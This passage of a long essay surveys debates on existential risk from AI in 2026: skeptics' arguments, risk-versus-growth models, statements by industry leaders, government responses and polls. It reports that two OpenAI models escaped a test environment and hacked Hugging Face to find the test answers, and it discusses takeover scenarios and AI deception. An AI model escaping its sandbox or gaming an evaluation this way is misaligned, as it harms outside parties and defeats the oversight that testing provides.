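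In April 2026, LeCun called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He wants systems with a world model, which predicts the results of actions and so allows planning. At a summit in India, he also doubted that superintelligence was near (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). In May, Axios quoted him calling extinction fears "extremely destructive", partly because, he said, they depress teenagers (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

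LeCun's low opinion of language models has held up poorly, now that their successors finish day-long software tasks and prove famous conjectures. He could still be right that they lack something important, such as a good grasp of the physical world. But that would not be very reassuring, because his own research aims to supply what is missing. If it succeeds, the result will be an AI that plans with a model of the world, which is what Carlsmith's first premise describes.

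In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he said he had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to wipe out humanity in a mock exercise, and in 2025 he still called AGI overhyped. He expects people to see dangerous abilities coming and to improve their control as they go, so he in effect rejects the "no second try" premise. The Mars comparison no longer fits, and his experiment is weak evidence because MIRI also expects a system that can't defeat humanity to be harmless.

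The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They also dispute the premise that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, arguing that intelligence isn't the same as power and that people can limit a system's access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down even if its goals are imperfect.

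AI's mathematical results don't refute this, because a proof needs no permits, factories or customers. The claim about slow adoption is easier to challenge. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to become widespread at work after they became invaluable there, and that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. His median estimate is that AI will surpass the top human geniuses four years after AGI, but that AGI will take ten years to take over even half of knowledge work. If he is right, the most dangerous systems could exist inside a few companies while most offices were still adopting their predecessors. Slow adoption would then protect people only if those companies had good controls.

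### Accelerate everything, or the defences first

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks developing AI too slowly is more dangerous than developing it too quickly. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that intelligence has produced nearly every improvement in human life, from medicine to higher wages, and that AI will multiply it. He said AI could give every child a tutor and every scientist a collaborator. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, likened slowing AI down to murder, because it would allow deaths that AI could have prevented. The online movement effective accelerationism also opposes slowing down.

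The benefits are plausible. His weakest step is dismissing the danger on the grounds that AI is not alive and therefore doesn't want anything. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still selects moves that help it win. If the danger can't be dismissed, the argument that delay causes deaths is incomplete, because haste might cause deaths too.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of this optimism but put his p(doom) at about 10% in 2023. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people before those that make attacks easier. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proven to be secure. He also wants these defences to be decentralised, so that people can feel safe without a world government.

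Such defences would make it harder for a superintelligence to take over. Carlsmith told Soares that plausible takeover scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology and near-unlimited hacking, and d/acc aims to defend against two of those three. Most of the defences would also be worth having even if AI never became dangerous. But they may not be ready in time, and they do little against an AI that persuades people to hand over power. Buterin acknowledged the timing problem in 2025 and suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

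### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turned the choice into an economic model. Suppose that each year of running a powerful AI makes incomes grow at a rate *g*, but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk until

v(c) = g/δ

where *c* is consumption per person and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where *u* is well-being and *u′* is how much a little more consumption adds to it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v* is about 6.

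As an illustration, Jones assumes 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so society should keep going until *v* rises from 6 to 10. The time this takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra income loses value.

If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* grows only with the logarithm of consumption. Raising *v* by 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so under the model a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. If γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. *v* then reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of about 4%.

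LEAP's experts expected growth of 5% in rich countries by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At that growth rate, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the AI isn't worth running at all.

In a second version of the model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. With γ at 2, well-being is 6 today on a scale where death is 0, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth would bring a discounted average of 6.5. Instant infinite wealth is therefore worth an extinction risk of at most 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7%.

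Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, Jones's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. The comparison is then between 6.5/0.02 = 325 without AI and 7/0.015 = 467 with it, which makes the acceptable risk 30%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
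| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

More money soon stops improving people's lives, but another healthy year stays valuable. The argument for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on the medical advances it could bring.

Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. It also assumes that survivors share in the growth, which gradual disempowerment could prevent. Finally, it omits the option of making the AI safer first. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that option, and corrected calculations from 2025 show that pausing is sometimes best.

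### Bostrom and the cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, who helped make AI risk a serious academic subject, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and might behave well only while it was too weak to do otherwise. He concluded that reducing existential risk is humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposed that the transition had gone well and asked what people would do once machines could do everything better. He thought people could still find pleasure and beauty and create their own purposes, though much of what now gives life meaning would lose its practical point.

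Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to take the gamble. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence could keep their risk of death at a healthy 20-year-old's level, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

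(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. Discounting each later year by 3% in the same simple model brings 97% down to about 44%.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk, he finds that waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. Many of his cases favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most useful.

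Andreessen's argument about delay counts the people who would die waiting for AI but leaves out those a pause could save by lowering the risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would save more of today's people than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The main disagreement is whether a pause would cut the risk that much, which the model can't determine.

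Bostrom's apparent change of mind since 2014 comes largely from the scope of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. The paper's forum version warns that it leaves out important factors that an overall judgement would have to include.

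The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring a rush and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison also has a flaw, whatever numbers are used. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies could make this decision for eight billion people, many of whom are young, healthy and in no hurry.

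## What AI leaders, governments and the public say

The heads of the companies that could build smarter-than-human AI have seen systems that outsiders haven't. For example, the OpenAI model that solved a Millennium Prize problem was stronger than the company's newest public model, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But company heads can gain from almost anything they say about the future. Excitement attracts investors, while alarm makes a product sound powerful and may bring rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Their statements therefore deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Polls measure opinion rather than risk, but they still matter because voters influence how governments handle the risk.

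### What the company heads hope and fear

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both the benefits and the risks of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither phrase refers specifically to human extinction.

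Dario Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. Amodei dismissed much of the doom talk of 2023 and 2024 as quasi-religious, but wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

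In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is compatible with his 25% forecast, because a forecast can include a guess about how people will behave, just as a doctor's forecast for a smoker includes a guess about whether the smoker will quit.

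Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had begun and would feel manageable, with scientific progress and abundant energy in the 2030s, although he still put solving alignment first. He gave no probability in any of these statements. In September 2026 he became more cautious again and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

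Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, hopes AI can help cure all diseases, perhaps within a decade or so. In 2025 he declined to give a p(doom) because a number would imply precision that doesn't exist, but he called the risk "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". In January 2026 he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

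His co-founder Shane Legg was willing to give numbers much earlier. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast that no longer looks eccentric. He put the chance of it causing human extinction within a year of arriving at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he registered his own AI company, xAI, and later that month signed an open letter asking for a pause. In 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20% and the chance of a good outcome at 80%. These add up to 100%, so he gave no probability to Ana's mediocre future or to survival without control. He expects AI to make goods so plentiful that everybody could have a high income. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk replied that Amodei was right.

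### Why worried people build it anyway

These men justify their work in much the same way, arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so it is better if careful people build it first. Worry that the leading company was careless has produced a new competitor three times. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared Google would control the technology. Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk then started xAI, saying that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

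In his defence, Amodei points to a mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

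The mechanism may well spread practices that cost rivals little. It is much less likely to make them slow down, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. Amodei in effect concedes this by asking for industry-wide coordination and government support. Whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk, as he believes, depends on how the industry would have developed without it, which nobody can observe.

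Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but objects to letting him set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Quartz similarly read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would benefit the company in the lead. That is a reason to distrust the rules Anthropic prefers, but not a reason to conclude that the danger is invented.

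### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and neither had built a career on warning about AI. Hinton used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind in early 2023, partly because language models had begun to do things like explain why a joke was funny, and partly because of how digital systems share knowledge.

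A thousand copies of one model can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge a sentence at a time. Hinton also noticed that models with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain stored far more facts than any person, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than the brain's. He left Google that May to speak freely.

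In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. He has said that his own estimate would be above 50%, but that he lowers it because other well-informed people disagree. This is reasonable for one person, but it means his published figure isn't an independent estimate. If every expert adjusted in the same way, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

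Bengio had also expected human-level AI to take decades, until he spent time with ChatGPT. He has said that he wondered whether his grandson would have a life in 20 years, and that he found it hard to accept that his life's work might be harmful.

Both have since found some reason for hope. In 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said the idea made him more optimistic. But that December he said he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because AI had improved faster than he expected, including at deceiving people.

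Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He is judging his own project, though, and a safe design protects people only if companies that earn more from goal-seeking agents also use it.

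### From a pause to the means of slowing down

The letter Musk signed in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signers, who included Bengio, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major company paused its training.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Hinton and Bengio signed it. The statement showed that fear of extinction from AI was respectable, but it didn't commit the signers to do anything, and someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%.

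*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone.

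The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option to pause, rather than an immediate pause. The statement came after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

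### September 2026

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Later that week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He later told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future if progress didn't slow.

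In a post supporting Coxon, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That admission is more informative than his percentage, because he is unusually well placed to know the company's plans. It also doesn't obviously help Anthropic's reputation.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, but not a halt. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack suggested a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

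He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. In November he also outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

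Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He has a point about alignment experiments, but a slowdown also requires ways to verify that rivals are complying. Governments could have begun work on those in 2023, however weak the models were, and Anthropic employees were still asking for them three years later.

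Some evidence casts doubt on the companies' sincerity. In Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But OpenAI had paused part of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has since let evaluators in. Those actions were burdensome or intrusive, so they are better evidence of sincerity than the essays.

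### Governments change the subject, then start talking

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Governments did acknowledge catastrophic risk early, but they then turned to other issues. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

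By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis was on investment and access. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and Britain soon renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The warnings of September 2026 did not persuade President Trump to slow down. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Amodei had made that dismissal easier by warning in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

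On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

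Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In a US document, "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot.

Talks with China produced somewhat more. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Trump had refused broader cooperation by 2 October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control".

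A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, and regular contact may make a later agreement easier. But neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI. Bessent's argument against pausing assumes that China would refuse to join, and a verifiable offer of a joint slowdown would test that assumption.

### What the public thinks

Americans mostly want AI to develop more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. Later that month, AP-NORC and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI's pace and danger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the AP-NORC results, which come from interviews with 2,140 adults and have a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.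 Quinnipiac's results are in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier YouGov poll (2026) allows a rough comparison over time.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Speed of AI's advance | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Labow for AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
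| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was already high in May and apparently didn't rise after the September warnings, though the comparison is inconclusive because it relies on two pollsters who worded their questions differently. Party differences may have grown. In YouGov's late May and early June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

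Even a 1% risk of extinction could reasonably concern somebody, so the 73% who are concerned about human survival are not necessarily predicting extinction. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming it. Most Americans also support restraint but distrust the executives who now recommend it. While 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

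Surveys commissioned by campaigners need more careful reading, because the sponsor chooses the questions. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The poll found that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. The British poll is older than the American one and predates most of the incidents described above.

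These results fit LEAP's finding that the public is less hopeful than experts about AI's effect on the United States. They also fit the Bentley–Gallup survey, which found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026 after their attitudes had improved for two years (Gallup, 2026).

People in China are far more positive about AI than Americans or Britons. The public relations firm Edelman found in late 2025 that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

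Several things could explain the gap. Many Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive as living standards rose rapidly, while Americans associate recent technology with social media and lost jobs. State censorship of Chinese media also limits how much criticism people read and may discourage them from voicing their own. Online surveys in China reach a more urban and educated group than the population as a whole, so they probably exaggerate the difference. Both surveys covered AI in general or ordinary products, so they don't show that people in China would accept a higher risk of extinction, or have thought about one.
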